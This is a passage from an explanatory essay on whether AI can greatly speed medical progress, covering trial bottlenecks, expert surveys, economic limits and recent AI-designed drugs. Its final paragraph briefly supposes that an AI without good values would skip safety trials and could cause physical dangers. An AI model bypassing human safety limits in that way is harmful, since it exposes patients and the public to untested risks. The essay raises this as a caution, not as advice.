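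The forecast concerns the total amount of progress, so parallel work makes it more plausible. A thousand treatments that each need four one-year rounds could all be ready after four years if they were developed in parallel. The forecast would fail if progress turned out to depend on long chains of treatments, in which researchers must confirm each one in people before they can conceive of the next. A chain of ten, at a year each, would take the whole decade.

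Aging is the hardest case. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan, but acknowledges in a footnote that people may not know within five to ten years that it has happened. A validated biomarker of aging would help, but researchers don't have one yet.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a very intelligent AI would need far fewer experiments than people do (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they say such an AI could find an answer in existing data, invent a faster test, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It could also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

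Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. It had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during an eclipse in 1919. They say that careful thinkers could tell from the Mercury result that the theory was right, without waiting for the eclipse.

Medical researchers already use some of these methods. The SABRE project established bone density as a surrogate using data from old trials, and COSMOS tested a multivitamin and cocoa extract in the same participants. A more capable AI could probably find many more opportunities to use them.

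Einstein could work from a few equations and precise measurements, but biology is a less favourable subject than planetary motion. Nobody has equations for a human body, and much of what happens in one remains unmeasured. The other examples don't transfer well to medicine either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because its methods improved. But that shortened the project by only 13 percent, and the time saved was accumulation time, since laboratories can divide up the reading of DNA. Covering ten guesses at once could mean giving a patient ten drugs. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing unacceptable harm, the combination would have at least a 65 percent chance of causing it.

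In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models the gain from AI as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think the bottlenecks are weak because thought can substitute for experiments, while Teslo thinks they are strong in medicine.

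Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who leaned towards Teslo's view. The survey asked about projects they had led, which had taken six years on average, and whether future AI could do cognitive work 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. All seven who answered for experiment design thought the proposed speedup was too high, as did seven of eight for running experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in writing papers and getting ethics approval. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

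Eight people is a very small sample, and they were experts in biology, not in AI. Their doubts about hypotheses could prove wrong if AI becomes much more capable, but those about experiments deserve more weight because they know how long cells, animals and patients take to respond.

Even an AI that could predict a drug's effects without a trial would have to convince other people that its predictions were reliable. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should require a randomised trial when nothing else can settle the uncertainty, and should check models against real patient outcomes. By the rule of three, an AI would have to predict 100 trials without an error before observers could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 3 percent. Companies could run those trials in parallel, but building the record would still take as long as the slowest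 trial. Old trials would count toward the 100 only if the AI had never seen their results.

### Is the economy too small for better medicine?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think both sides put too much emphasis on medical research. They argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) that the world economy is too small to support the technologies that could extend life past 120, such as machines that repair individual cells.

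Barnett and colleagues use MRI scanners as an example. In 1925 no amount of money for medical research could have produced one, because scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, which other industries had to develop first. Penicillin was discovered in 1928 but remained a laboratory curiosity until the 1940s, when wartime investment made mass production possible. They conclude that AI will help medicine most by doing ordinary work across the economy. Their company builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, so it would benefit if investors accepted this conclusion.

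The argument is convincing for new kinds of machine but less so for a new tablet, which existing factories can often make. A larger economy would shorten only some of the waits. It could pay for aging trials with 100,000 people instead of 3,000, which would cut the wait for deaths from 17 years to six in the earlier example, but more industry would not shorten the remaining six years. If radical treatments need new industries, they have to wait for construction as well as trials, which makes a five-to-ten-year forecast harder to meet.

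Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani cover a wider range of obstacles in *Will AI solve medicine?*, a Works in Progress podcast episode of more than four hours. They spend less than an hour on drug discovery and the rest on animal models, efficacy, safety, manufacturing, funding and trust.

### What has AI sped up so far?

AI has shortened the search for new drugs, but there is no sign yet that it has shortened the whole path to approval. Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. Amodei acknowledged that month that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

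Several large drug companies told Reuters in November that AI had cut by up to half the time they need to produce new molecules and move them into trials. Novartis said its average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. If the companies' own figures are right, Novartis saves 12 to 18 months of the 10 to 15 years that the industry says it takes to bring a drug to market, or roughly 7 to 15 percent.

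Sanofi's claim is more interesting because it involves human trials. The company says an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which saved at least a year. But nobody will know whether Sanofi chose the best dose unless it tests others.

AI may also have raised the success rate in early trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did equally well in phase 2. The sample was small, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare. Meanwhile, IQVIA's estimate of total development time rose to ten years, matching the longest of the past decade.

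Equal results in phase 2 suggest that AI isn't just pushing weak drugs through phase 1. If the share passing phase 1 rose from 50 to 75 percent and nothing else changed, companies would get 50 percent more approvals from the same number of candidates, but each approved drug would take as long as before.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender, looks at where an improvement would matter most. Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that better success rates in clinical trials, especially around phase 2, would help more than equal improvements elsewhere. Most AI work is on finding molecules, because data are plentiful there. Shaywitz also discusses an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, who worries that AI is getting good at designing drugs for the wrong targets, since researchers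 often don't know which molecule in the body a drug should act on.

Some AI-discovered drugs have already failed. For example, Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis tablet from the Japanese company Takeda. A phase 3 trial compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved drug of the same type, in 606 adults (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on the older drug. A trial of about 150 people would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference this large. Takeda would still have needed data from more people to assess safety, and its two other main trials followed patients for up to a year.

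The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). IntuitionLabs, which sells AI software to drug makers, says the drug's design began around 2016. The process will therefore have taken about eleven years, even though researchers can measure the drug's benefit in 16 weeks. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its designers relied on physics-based simulations and aimed at a target that other researchers had already validated.

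Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, fits the label better. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, which has no results yet. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks.

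A melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck succeeded in phase 3, helping patients live longer without the cancer returning. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls it perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. The companies use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour to target, so the result is more evidence that AI can be a useful part of a treatment than that it can speed up drug development.

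### Where would an intelligence explosion have to wait?

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Much of that research is software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly test a program or check a formal proof without waiting for anything to grow, heal or wear out. Koller contrasts code, which a compiler can check, with drugs, whose final test is a human trial. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies in four years. A typical drug spends more than twice that long in trials and review.

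AI could improve many times during a single trial. Lecanemab's main trial lasted about 42 months. If a much better generation of AI arrived every six months, a company that started such a trial would finish it seven generations later, with a drug that AI could by then improve on. The company could abandon the trial and start again with a better drug, but if it did so with each new generation, it would never finish a trial.

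Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will speed up other sciences less than people imagine, because intelligence will stop being the main limit. This seems right wherever people need to see a slow result before they act. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a drug is safe over ten years has to wait ten years or trust a prediction.

Engineers often use a product before they know how long it will last. Nobody has seen a cable after 80 years in a reactor, but operators can install one, inspect it and replace it if necessary. Manufacturers sold solar panels for years before the backsheets cracked. Long material tests therefore limit what engineers know about durability more than how fast they can build. Robots or factories that can be shown to work within days could spread much sooner than a drug for aging, although building them and obtaining energy and raw materials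 would still take time.

Trials are also slow partly because people choose not to expose patients to untested drugs. Amodei notes that an AI with good values would respect such limits, but an AI without good values, or a person using AI to cause harm, would have no reason to run a safety trial. The length of clinical trials is therefore a good reason to expect cures to arrive well after the AI that designs them, but it doesn't imply that any physical dangers from AI would also arrive slowly.
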